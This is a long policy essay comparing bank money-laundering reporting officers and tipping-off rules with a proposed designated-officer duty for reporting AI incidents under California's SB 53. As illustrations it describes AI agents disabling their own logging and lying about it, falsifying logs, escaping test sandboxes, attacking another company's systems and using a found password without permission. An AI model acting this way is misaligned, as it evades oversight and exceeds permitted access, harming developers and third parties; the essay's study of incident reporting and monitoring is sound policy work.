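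Proving that senior managers are to blame can be difficult. The FCA also pursued Sonali's chief executive, Mohammad Prodhan, for failing to oversee Smith's department and give it enough resources. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the FCA decided in 2018 to fine him £76,400, more than four times Smith's fine, but the matter ended in a public censure. Critics who worry about scapegoats have a fair point in this case, since Smith, who was overworked, lost his profession and £17,900, while Prodhan was only censured.

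The FCA had more success in 2026 with Kasim Garipoglu, the owner and chief executive of an online trading business, whom it banned from the industry. Unlike Smith, senior compliance staff in London had raised serious concerns about Garipoglu's decisions, but he consistently ignored them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a nutshell*. He also had his staff take a compulsory anti-money-laundering test for him (FCA, 2026).

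### Does the threat change what officers do?

Haider's case best illustrates the argument for liability. He had the evidence and authority to close the outlets but gave way to the sales department. If he had expected to pay $250,000 and lose his occupation for three years, he might have closed them. But his example doesn't deter everyone, since Canaccord's failures continued for years after his settlement became public.

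Cases like these can't show how often the threat works, because regulators publish notices about officers who failed, but nobody publishes them about officers who closed outlets for fear of a fine. A study would need to compare officers who face personal liability with similar officers who don't. That is hard to do because a country usually changes the rules for all its officers at once, often while also raising fines on banks. The Italian study by Gara and colleagues measured the effect of disciplining banks and did not separate out the effect on individual officers. Comparing Britain with the United States wouldn't settle the question either, because their systems differ in too many ways besides who has the duty to report.

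In theory, personal liability should cause more defensive reporting than an equal fine on the bank. In Takáts's model, the bank weighs the fine against the cost of filing. An officer who decides alone doesn't bear that cost, because the bank pays for the staff time, but could lose a career over a missed report. That officer would report a customer on almost any suspicion, unless a colleague pressed hard against filing.

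The four cases should reassure officers somewhat, because all of them involved repeated warnings, unread reports and whole areas of business that nobody monitored, rather than an honest mistake about one customer. According to Sidley's *Chief Compliance Officer Discipline Remains on FINRA's Radar* (2026), FINRA punishes compliance chiefs for supervisory failings only if the firm has given them supervisory responsibility, expressly or by implication. Morrison Foerster reported that American enforcement agencies as a whole were still concentrating on wilful misconduct in autumn 2026. But an officer who sees only the headline about a $450,000 fine may decide to report everything. British law, as written, is harsher on honest mistakes because it uses a negligence test.

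There is even less evidence about recruitment. Risk and compliance vacancies at British financial technology firms rose by about 26% in the year before 2026, and money laundering reporting officers were among the most sought after, according to the trade site FF News. Firms may be creating more of these jobs or struggling to fill them, but neither would prove that liability was deterring candidates. Even a modest deterrent could matter more to AI companies, which would have fewer candidates to choose from because their officer would need to understand both AI models and the law.

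### Protection for officers who report honestly

The American safe harbour protects a bank and its staff from lawsuits by customers they report. It wouldn't have helped Haider if he had closed the 49 outlets and the company had pushed him out for losing business. An officer also needs protection from their employer. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a whistleblowing law, may protect an officer in Smith's position who takes concerns to the FCA.

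California protects AI company employees who report to a government agency if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken SB 53, for example by not reporting a critical safety incident. Those responsible for handling such incidents can also report a serious public danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the internal reporting channel, but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion has used the channel correctly, but may have no claim under this law if the company identifies and fires them.

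The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial sum for a large developer. The employee can also sue for damages, which could cost the company much more.

The protection for reporting a catastrophic risk covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list Cal OES, the agency that receives companies' incident reports. A designated officer who told Cal OES about a near miss, such as an agent's unauthorised internet access, which is neither a critical safety incident nor clearly illegal, might therefore have no protection. To encourage officers to volunteer such information, a law would need to protect them even when they turn out to be wrong.

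Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law leaves the heaviest responsibility with individual employees. An employee who sees a danger that the company isn't required to report must choose between keeping quiet and risking a career. Outside organisations that test models are worse off, because legislators removed their protection from the bill at the last minute and companies can bind them with non-disclosure agreements. With a designated officer, employees could tell one person and go back to work, as a bank cashier does. The officer would take on the risk, and would know about it before accepting the job.

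### An officer the company can overrule

An engineer reports to the company's safety officer that the programming agent from the earlier example switched off its own logging and lied about it. The head of research thinks the behavior was a bug and wants to release the model on Thursday.

If the company created the post itself, the officer can recommend telling the state and the chief executive can refuse. Neither has broken the law, provided the event isn't a critical safety incident. The officer can then accept the decision or become a whistleblower. But if a law required the officer to report serious losses of control, the officer could tell the head of research that keeping quiet would be an offence, and wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the report was good for the company. This is probably the most useful effect of personal liability, and it works even if the state never prosecutes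 anybody.

The officer's own incentives would still matter. In the earlier example, an incident had a 50% chance of counting as reportable and a 10% chance of discovery, and the company saved money by keeping quiet. An officer who would lose $1 million in fines and future earnings for wrongly staying silent faces an expected loss of $50,000 from silence. If reporting brings a 10% chance of losing a job worth $400,000, the expected loss from reporting is $40,000, and the officer reports. If the chance of losing the job is 20%, that loss rises to $80,000 and the officer keeps quiet. The state could then get the officer to report by raising the personal penalty until the officer stood to lose more than $1.6 million, or by making the officer harder to fire, which would scare away fewer applicants.

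The officer's pay could undo any incentive to report that personal liability creates. If the officer owns $5 million of the company's shares and expects a report to reduce their value by 2%, reporting costs the officer another $100,000. An officer who is supposed to be independent should not have most of their wealth in the company.

The officer also needs staff and computing power. Haider had final authority and didn't use it, whereas Smith lacked the staff to find out what was happening. An AI officer with strong legal powers but only two assistants could have the same problem as Smith.

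### What could an officer know about automated research?

At an hour per agent, reviewing the activity of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would take one person 20 working weeks. No officer could follow an automated research system that closely, so it would be unfair to punish one for not noticing what a particular agent did.

An officer could still know a good deal about the monitoring. They could keep a list of every place where agents run and check which have a working monitor. That would catch the AI equivalent of Smith's second payment system. They could find out how many alerts nobody has read, and whether somebody has capped the number of alerts to match what the staff can review, as U.S. Bank did. They could also plant a harmless fake incident now and then to see whether it reaches them.

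They should also ask about teams that report nothing. At Sonali and Canaccord, a lack of internal reports was a sign that staff weren't recognising suspicious activity or weren't looking for it. If one research team runs thousands of agents and reports nothing in six months, while a similar team reports 12 losses of control, the officer should visit the first team. Underreporting is harder to spot than in a bank because nobody yet knows how many incidents are normal, but the officer could start by comparing teams.

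### What should the officer be liable for?

Punishing an AI officer for a wrong judgement would be a mistake, at least when the officer looked at the evidence and decided for a sensible reason. Experts disagreed about whether the Hugging Face attack met California's definition even after the attack became public. An officer who could go to prison for judging such a question wrongly would report everything or refuse the job. British law's negligence test for nominated officers is therefore a poor model for AI incidents.

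An ignored internal report is a much better basis for liability. Even a regulator who knows little about AI can check when the officer received a particular warning and whether they dealt with it. The strongest evidence against Haider and LaFontaine was of this kind. The same test would have been fair at OpenAI if, as British Columbia alleges, reviewers recommended telling the police about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter. An officer would be liable for leaving that recommendation unread, but not for considering it and honestly rejecting it. If a chief executive blocked the report, the chief executive should be penalized, as Garipoglu was.

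An officer can avoid this kind of liability by making sure few warnings arrive. The officer should therefore also be liable for monitoring gaps they knew about and did nothing to fix. If they asked for more staff and the board refused, a written record of the request should protect them and become evidence against the board.

Some duty to keep records seems necessary, and writing a short note on each of 80 incidents a year would take an AI company very little work. But reports about users could run to thousands a week, and requiring a note on every decision not to report a user would encourage defensive reporting, as it can at banks.

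Heavy penalties for missing records can also lead people to falsify them. When FINRA asked Canaccord for proof that staff had reviewed the surveillance reports, two compliance employees falsified records of the reviews. The firm later fired them. Forgetting to make a record should lead to a small fine on the company at most, and the severe personal penalties should be for people who falsify one. The officer's system could automatically record when each warning arrived and who opened it, in a log that neither the staff nor the agents can edit.

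## Should reports be kept secret from the people they concern?

If the Ohio bank reports the florist, nobody at the bank is allowed to tell the florist. A criminal who knew about the report could move the money, destroy documents or leave the country. The florist might also guess that the report came from the cashier who heard the question about cash limits, and take revenge on the cashier. FinCEN gives both reasons for secrecy in *Advisory FIN-2010-A014* (2010), and adds that leaks could deter banks from filing.

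Secrecy also protects the person in the report. Australia's Attorney-General's Department says in *Broader reforms to simplify, clarify and modernise the regime* that the tipping-off offence protects the customer's reputation, among other things, because the customer may turn out to be a victim of crime. An honest florist, for example, wouldn't want suppliers to hear about the bank's suspicions.

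### The reporting officer who warned his client

William Osmond, an English solicitor, was the money laundering reporting officer of his own firm. In 2013 he did the legal work on a £4 million loan that a client, James Ramsay, made towards the purchase of a house in Mayfair. On June 7, 2018, the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major fraud, phoned Osmond to say it had suspicions about the money. Osmond phoned Ramsay the next day and within a week flew to Malta to see him. They then worked out how to answer the investigators' questions, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v William Osmond* (2026). Osmond also forged a letter to give to the investigators.

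A jury convicted him of tipping off and forgery in 2023, and he received a nine-month suspended prison sentence. His lawyer argued that the prosecution had never shown that the warning changed the answers. The judges said it didn't have to. A warning need only be likely to harm the investigation at the time it is given, and they thought warning a suspect was inherently likely to do so.

The designated officer knows more than anyone else in the firm about who is under suspicion, and so can do the most damage by talking. Osmond had acted for Ramsay for over ten years. If this happened today, his firm might be liable too. According to *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, a 2026 act can make a company liable for a senior manager's tipping off even if nobody else there knew about it.

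### How strict are the rules?

The main difference between countries is whether a disclosure has to threaten an investigation before it is illegal.

| | Britain | United States | Australia since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff must not reveal | That someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered | A SAR, or anything that would reveal one exists | A report, or that the business has to make one |
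| Does harm matter? | Yes, it must be likely | No | Yes, if someone could reasonably expect it |
| May staff tell a regulator? | Yes, their own supervisor | Yes, FinCEN and the bank's examiners | Generally yes |

The British offence carries up to two years in prison under section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. It requires no intent or recklessness, as Burges Salmon writes. But under section 333D, *Other permitted disclosures etc*, people commit no offence if they neither know nor suspect that the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation, so a careless remark made without that knowledge or suspicion is not a crime.

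The American rule, in the eCFR, has no such test. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to hand it over and tell FinCEN about the request. Government officials may not release a SAR for use in a private lawsuit. The rule doesn't cover the facts behind the report, so the florist's deposits and wires remain ordinary bank records. Somebody suing the bank might get those records without learning whether the bank had filed a SAR.

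FATF Recommendation 21, as quoted in the Financial Crime Academy's *Confidentiality Of SARs And Tipping Off*, reads more like the American rule because it does not mention harm to an investigation.

Australia used to have a near-total ban as well. With limited exceptions, a business could not reveal that it had reported a customer, or anything from which somebody could reasonably infer this, even if revealing it could do no harm. The Attorney-General's Department concluded that the ban was hard to understand and prevented businesses from sharing information for legitimate reasons. It could also make it harder for firms in different corporate groups to share information about scams, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Imminent changes to tipping off prohibitions in AML/CTF Act*.

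Since March 31, 2025, a disclosure has been an offence only if it would prejudice an investigation or could reasonably be expected to. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of about A$39,000, or both. A disclosure can be an offence even before an investigation begins, because businesses must also consider future investigations, according to AUSTRAC's *Tipping off*.

The new test is more sensible, but it requires more judgement from staff. Under the old ban, an employee only had to know that reports were secret. Now the employee must consider who is listening and what that person might do. In one of AUSTRAC's hypothetical examples, a pub worker discusses a gambler's suspicious behaviour with the duty manager in front of a colleague who is friendly with the gambler. The colleague, who has had no training, tells the gambler, who then moves to another state. Since March 2026, businesses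 have had to maintain policies for preventing such disclosures.

### What secrecy costs customers and banks

Suppose the florist is honest. The cash came from a relative's house sale, and the florist split it up because a friend said large deposits attract tax inspectors. The bank reports the deposits and later closes the account. AUSTRAC advises Australian businesses in this position to give a genuine reason that doesn't mention the suspicion, such as that the customer's activities fall outside the firm's appetite for risk. The florist would learn nothing useful from this, and couldn't correct a mistake in a report they didn't know existed. American law also protects banks from being sued for not telling a customer about a report.

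British law makes a small exception to secrecy for customers whose payments are on hold as suspicious. When the authorities ask a court to extend the hold, the bank may tell the customer about the application, but only as much as is necessary.

Banks also find it hard to share information with each other. If the florist had spread the nine deposits across three banks, each would have seen only three. American banks may share the underlying facts to prepare a joint SAR, and the safe harbour covers joint reports. In Britain, firms could voluntarily share suspicions and file joint reports, known as "super SARs", but they first had to notify the NCA, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. That is a lot of effort for three deposits that look only slightly odd, so a bank would often have to be quite suspicious already before it asked the other banks, even though their information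 might be what made the deposits suspicious.

Brendan Thomas, AUSTRAC's chief executive, defended the Australian reform partly on the grounds that sharing information within and between businesses helps to stop money laundering (AUSTRAC, 2025). Any increase in sharing under the reform will be easier to measure than any increase in warnings to suspects, because a suspect who has been warned has no reason to tell anyone.

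### What the FinCEN Files showed

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series of stories based on about 2,100 leaked SARs. They reported that large banks had kept moving money for customers the banks themselves had reported as suspicious.

Natalie Edwards, a senior FinCEN employee, had already pleaded guilty in January 2020 to conspiring to disclose SARs unlawfully, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel. Banks can do nothing about leaks from inside the government, and any of the thousands of people with access to FinCEN's database could leak SARs too.

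A few weeks before the stories appeared, FinCEN warned that disclosing SARs without authority could compromise investigations and threaten the safety of those who file them. It referred the matter to the Justice Department, according to the law firm Buckley's *FinCEN reiterates criminality of unauthorized SAR disclosures*. The warning doesn't show that the leak damaged any particular case, but the danger was real, since a suspect who found their own name in a published SAR would have learned what Osmond's client learned. The journalists seem to have recognised this, as BuzzFeed published only six of the SARs and redacted them.

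In an article for KYC360, a compliance news site, Eric Sohn of Dow Jones Risk & Compliance argued that the leaked reports were too few to judge the system by. American institutions filed about 21 million SARs from 1999 to 2017, the years the leak covered, so the journalists had roughly one in 10,000, and those were not chosen at random. Three of the six SARs on BuzzFeed's site concerned the same conduct, which HSBC had reported over five months, so adding up the sums in different reports might count some money twice.

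Sohn also pointed out that the authorities sometimes ask a bank to leave an account open so they can watch it. Australia's Attorney-General's Department proposed making this a formal procedure, in which police could send a bank a "keep open notice" lasting six months and renew it twice. An outsider who reads a leaked SAR and sees that the bank kept the customer for another year can't tell whether the bank was helping the police or only wanted the fees.

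This is a fair defence of the banks, but also a good argument against so much secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell a bank that files a SAR and carries on as before from one that is cooperating with the police, or an authority that never reads the SAR from one that is investigating quietly. The public learned about Germany's unfinished reports only because members of parliament kept asking questions.

Outsiders can check much of this without publishing any names. The Law Commission's staff read over 600 British reports, and the GAO surveyed thousands of people who use American ones, and neither exercise warned a suspect. An auditor with the right to follow a sample of reports from the bank to the police could find out how often nobody acted on them, which would be more informative than a leak.

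### Should a chatbot user learn about a report?

The banks' main reason for secrecy also applies to reports about dangerous users of AI. Suppose a company reports a user who has been asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the user finds out, they can delete their files and switch to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see the conversations. The police would lose that evidence and the chance to watch what the user does next.

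Banning the account can have the same effect, since users can infer from a ban that somebody has noticed them. But a chatbot company has a weaker case than a bank for leaving an account open to help the police, because the florist's account can only move money, while a capable model might help the user carry out the attack. The company could ban the user and give a general reason, as AUSTRAC suggests for banks, or keep the account open with the dangerous capabilities switched off, though the user might notice that too.

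Secrecy rules need more exceptions for threats of violence than for money laundering. If a user names somebody they intend to kill, that person should be warned. If lawmakers copied the American bank rule, the company could pass on the threat without mentioning the report. AUSTRAC likewise lets businesses tell victims of scams and identity fraud what they need to know, as long as this isn't likely to harm an investigation.

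Talking a user out of a crime should also remain legal. Both British and Australian law let lawyers and some other professionals warn clients in order to dissuade them from committing an offence. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a shooting and suggests calling a helpline does something similar, without revealing anything about a report. But users may ask the chatbot directly whether the company has reported them. The simplest solution is to give the model no access to reports, so that it can truthfully answer that it has no access to them.

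A wrong report about a chatbot user is more serious than a wrong report about the florist, because chatbot conversations are much more revealing than bank statements. De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards for such a monitoring system. It could scan only for a fixed list of catastrophic dangers, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and send the government nothing from conversations it hadn't flagged. The law could stop the police from using the material for lesser crimes, and could let users sue if somebody improperly looked at or shared their data.

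A user could sue only after learning of the report, so that last right would be of little use unless the secrecy ended at some point. AUSTRAC says that a disclosure is generally unlikely to harm an investigation that has finished, so an offence based on harm would let the company tell the user once the investigation was over. A ban like the American one would keep the report secret indefinitely, even from someone the police had cleared years before.

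AI companies also have a good reason to share user reports with each other. De Mello Barreto notes that a user banned by one company can move to another company's model, or use several from the start, and proposes central reporting to alert other developers. Sharing reports might stop some dangerous people, but it could also lock a harmless novelist out of every major chatbot because one company misread a plot outline. Under strict secrecy, none of the companies could tell the novelist why. If companies share reports, they should probably treat each other's warnings as a reason to review the user's conversations, not as sufficient grounds for a ban.

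### Who would a self-report warn?

When an AI company reports a failure of its own model, there is usually no outside suspect who could be tipped off. There was none when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and telling Hugging Face more about the attack once it was over would have helped the victim.

A company should still keep some information secret. If an employee copied the model's weights, the company should keep its suspicions from that employee. A report that explains exactly how an agent got out of a test environment could help hackers until the company fixes the hole. An agent that falsifies its logs, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, could learn from the investigators' notes which of its actions they had missed, so the company should keep those notes on a system that its agents can't reach.

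These reasons mostly justify secrecy for a few days or weeks. Once the company has dismissed the thief or fixed the hole, it can safely tell other developers, who may need to know. Suppose five companies use the same software to isolate their agents during tests, and it has a flaw that lets agents onto the internet. One company discovers this in February 2027. Each of the other four has an escape every three months until it learns of the flaw. If they hear about it within a week, they will probably have no escapes before then. If they don't hear until January 2028, they will have about 15 between them.

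The main argument for keeping self-reports secret for longer is that companies might file more of them. In the earlier example, a company expected to lose $5 million in legal costs if it reported an incident, and only $550,000 if it kept quiet. Confidentiality might prevent those legal costs, but the company would still stay silent unless the chance of incurring them fell below 11%. Keeping the report out of the newspapers wouldn't be enough, because the state could still sue.

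### What California keeps secret

SB 53's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports, reports from employees, and companies' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES must give access to reports about internal use only to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. That is a much smaller group than the thousands who can search FinCEN's database, so a leak like Edwards's is less likely.

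The law has no tipping-off offence. The exemption only stops members of the public from using the records law to get the state's copy, and the company may still publish its report or send it to a competitor. The reporting section also has no equivalent of the American bank rule on subpoenas, so someone suing an AI company could presumably ask for its incident reports.

It makes sense to leave the company free to talk, but California does little to spread the information if the company chooses not to. The law lets the state pass reports to other parts of government but doesn't mention other AI developers, who could often make the best use of them.

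Other developers may instead have to rely on the annual summary, which starts in 2027 and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. A technical description of the flaw in the testing software might well have to be left out for one of these reasons. An anonymised total, such as three cases of deception by models, would do little to help a rival's engineers.

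Removing names may not protect the companies very well, because there are so few frontier developers. If a summary described a single theft of weights, many people in the industry could guess whose they were. The florist is much harder to pick out of FinCEN's statistics, which combine millions of reports.

Cal OES could meet the two needs separately by publishing a general summary for the public and promptly sending a technical warning to developers whose systems have the same flaw. It would not have to name who discovered the flaw. SB 53 doesn't clearly provide for such warnings, but the agency could ask the reporting company to pass the warning on or agree to its release.

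### Can an employee reveal that the officer did nothing?

Secrecy can also protect a designated officer who ignores reports. Suppose a British cashier reports the florist to the nominated officer and learns six months later that the officer never read the report. Complaining to the bank's regulator would reveal that somebody made an internal report, and Section 333A covers internal reports as well as those sent to the NCA.

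The cashier would still be safe, because section 333D allows disclosures to the firm's supervisory authority and disclosures made to detect or investigate a crime. The officer's silence may well be a crime. American bank employees can likewise reveal a SAR to FinCEN, the police or the agencies that examine the bank, and Australian employees can generally go to regulators and the police. But AUSTRAC gives telling a journalist about a customer's suspected crimes as an example of a disclosure that could prejudice an investigation.

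American law goes further and rewards some people who come forward. Auditors and compliance staff can claim a reward, which the similar law for securities fraud does not allow, and they can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them, according to *How Anti Money Laundering Whistleblowers Can Maximize Rewards & Stay Anonymous*, a page from Mahany & Ertl, a law firm that seeks such clients. The statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA)*, bars employers from retaliating and lets employees who sue over retaliation have a jury trial. A reward could matter a good deal to an AI safety officer who expects to lose a well-paid job.

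An AI law that copied the bank offence would need similar exceptions, and would have to name the authorities more carefully. A British bank employee can look up the bank's supervisor, but an AI company may have to report to four state offices, none of which supervises it as a bank regulator supervises a bank. An employee who tried to report a crime to the wrong office could commit the offence. The safest exception would cover disclosures to any public authority that handles AI incidents, the police and the employee's own lawyer.

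SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities that their company failed to report a critical safety incident, but an engineer who saw the incident may not know whether the company reported it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this gives the company a reason to tell staff when it has filed, so that they don't go to the attorney general unnecessarily. A strict tipping-off rule could prevent this, and could also conflict with the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for people who use the anonymous internal channel. A company that reports its own incident usually has nobody to tip off, so it should be free to tell the engineer whether it filed.

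Employees who make reports also need their identities kept confidential. California's attorney general or Cal OES may pass reports from employees, as well as companies, to other parts of government. They must consider certain risks first, but not the risk that somebody will recognise the employee. In a safety team of six people, the details of a complaint may be enough to identify who made it.

Some employees doubt that a report would achieve anything. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and he and Ganz don't say how many people answered, so the result may not be representative. Secrecy could make these doubts worse because employees can't see whether earlier reports led to anything. Ganz and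 Koch suggest that Americans might instead take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

Other employees might go to a journalist. If the story were about a near miss that the company had hidden, there would usually be no suspect to tip off, so an offence based on harm to an investigation would seldom apply. Under an American-style ban, the same conversation could be illegal if the employee revealed that a report existed. Even without a ban, the employee would be taking a large risk, because SB 53's protections do not mention the press.

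## How could a designated-officer duty for AI incidents be designed?

Lawmakers who want to give AI company staff a better option than taking a concern to the press could copy the system banks use, but other industries handle reports of danger quite differently. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine US industries other than banking: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

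They divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table compares banks' SARs, the Aviation Safety Reporting System for American pilots and other aviation workers, and California's SB 53 on each choice.

| Choice | Banks' SARs | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Catching criminals | Learning from mistakes | Evidence about AI risks |
| Who reports, and to whom | Banks, to the financial intelligence unit | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers, to Cal OES |
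| Type of incident | Suspected crime | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far things must have gone | Suspicion | A hazard or near miss | Harm, in most cases |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The authorities | Nobody, once NASA has removed it | Cal OES and other officials |
| What happens next | Investigators can search the reports | NASA gives feedback on hazards | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |

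Wei and Heim found that a reporting system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but rarely does in practice, because the two goals require opposite rules. An authority that wants to learn about mistakes needs people to admit them, and people who expect to be fined for them will keep quiet. A government with both aims may therefore need two systems.

Banks mostly avoid this conflict because they report suspicions about somebody else. An AI company that reports its own agent's escape is much like a pilot who reports flying into the wrong airspace, so aviation is probably a better guide than banking for self-reports.

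### What pilots get for owning up

A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which runs the reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the identifying details from the report and returns the strip of the form containing them to the pilot. The FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or repeat offenders.

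NASA has received over two million reports since 1975. Near misses matter because they are much more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury, so it misses nearly all of this information.

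The aviation system has been hard to copy. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim are unsure that AI developers would do better. The developers compete with each other and share little about their models. The industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, but an engineer who described an unreleased model would be easy to trace.

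A voluntary system also misses incidents that people prefer not to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. The paper proposes a hybrid system for AI in which companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. An independent board would investigate the causes of major incidents, as boards in the transport industry do.

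The public channel would catch cases that no officer inside an AI company could. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. When somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no company watching. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

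Compulsory reporting can change how companies behave, as well as inform governments. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that making companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. The study's author thought companies might have become more careful because they knew they would have to report.

### Proposals to change SB 53

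On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Requiring monitoring would improve the law, because a company that looks less carefully for incidents currently has less to report.

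OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow, though. It covers conduct by a model that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This includes the Hugging Face attack, but excludes the theft of model weights and cases where an agent deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's systems. SB 53 already covers the worst cases of both.

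An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that OpenAI's request for more regulation could help it keep its lead, since competitors may find it harder to absorb the cost of new safeguards. This could be true of expensive security requirements, but it is a weaker objection to a reporting duty, because any company big enough to fall under SB 53 can afford a designated officer.

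State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Newsom has since moved somewhat in that direction. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed officials to advise on extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones at large developers. The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

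The most detailed proposals on reporting are in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, published on the same day as Newsom's order. Kara would make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and would have independent investigators examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so. Governments would pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

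Wider definitions still leave doubt about what must be reported. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, Kara writes, but did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby language. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that uncertainty about what the European duty covers may partly explain this.

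Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that are each too minor to report, according to a comparison cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). An officer who receives reports from every team could add them up.

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 co-authors describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and the government verify their claims, an approach that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). If the law is meant to produce evidence, it makes little sense to collect reports only after disasters, which will hopefully be rare.

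### An illustrative law

The design below is an illustration, and no one has proposed it. It covers only self-reports. Reports about dangerous users would need different thresholds, a much faster route to the police, and far less paperwork per case.

1. Anyone who works on the company's models, including contractors, must tell the officer about any event that may have been a loss of control or a failed safeguard. As with British bank staff, a possibility that is more than fanciful is enough.
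2. The company names one officer, who must open each internal report by the end of the next working day and decide within five working days whether to report it to the state. Nobody in the company can overrule the decision.
3. If the officer decides not to report, they write a few sentences explaining what happened and why.
4. The officer must file an external report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a model used, or tried to use, a computer system without permission, that it evaded or tampered with monitoring, or that somebody copied its weights without permission. Several smaller events with one cause also count if together they point to such a failure. Nobody needs to have been hurt.
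5. Each year the regulator picks 20 of the cases that the officer did not report, and an independent auditor checks them.

An engineer can therefore report a hunch, and the state still receives only cases that somebody has examined. In the Netherlands, the state does this filtering itself.

The design also offers companies a bargain similar to the pilots'. The state could not fine a company for a near miss that it reported on time, unless someone there had caused it deliberately or the company had hidden a similar one before. It could fine the company for not reporting, and the officer for ignoring a warning. This partly resolves the conflict that Wei and Heim describe, because a company would run less risk of a fine by reporting a near miss than by hiding it.

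### A near miss, step by step

Suppose an AI company assigns some agents to speed up its payroll database. On Tuesday, March 2, 2027, a contractor reading their logs notices that one agent had found a password in an old file and used it to log in to a supplier's server. The agent looked at a list of folders, found nothing useful and logged out four minutes later. Nothing broke, and the supplier didn't notice.

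The contractor isn't sure this matters, since the supplier might have given permission. Finding out isn't the contractor's job, so they send the officer a five-line message before lunch. The reporting system records the time and saves a copy of the logs where neither staff nor agents can change it.

On Wednesday morning the officer opens the message and calls the supplier, which confirms on Friday that it gave no permission. The officer also searches earlier internal reports and finds one from January about a different agent that had copied a password from the same file into its notes but never tried to use it. The officer had closed that case with a note saying that the agent had not gained access to anything and that the team had deleted the file. Nobody had checked whether there were other copies.

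The head of research thinks the login was a bug and worries that a report will delay a release. Under SB 53 the company might not have to report it, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one. OpenAI's definition might cover the case, depending partly on whether the server held anything confidential. Under the illustrative law, the officer only has to decide whether the agent used a system without permission. It did, so on Monday, March 8, a day before the deadline, the officer sends the state a one-page report. The report mentions the January case and lists the number of other copies of the file as unknown.

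An official phones the next day with questions. The company promises to remove stored passwords from every place its agents work. Two weeks later, it amends its report to add that it found 11 more copies of the file. The official checks the fix in April. Meanwhile, the state warns other developers, without naming the company, that agents are using passwords they come across.

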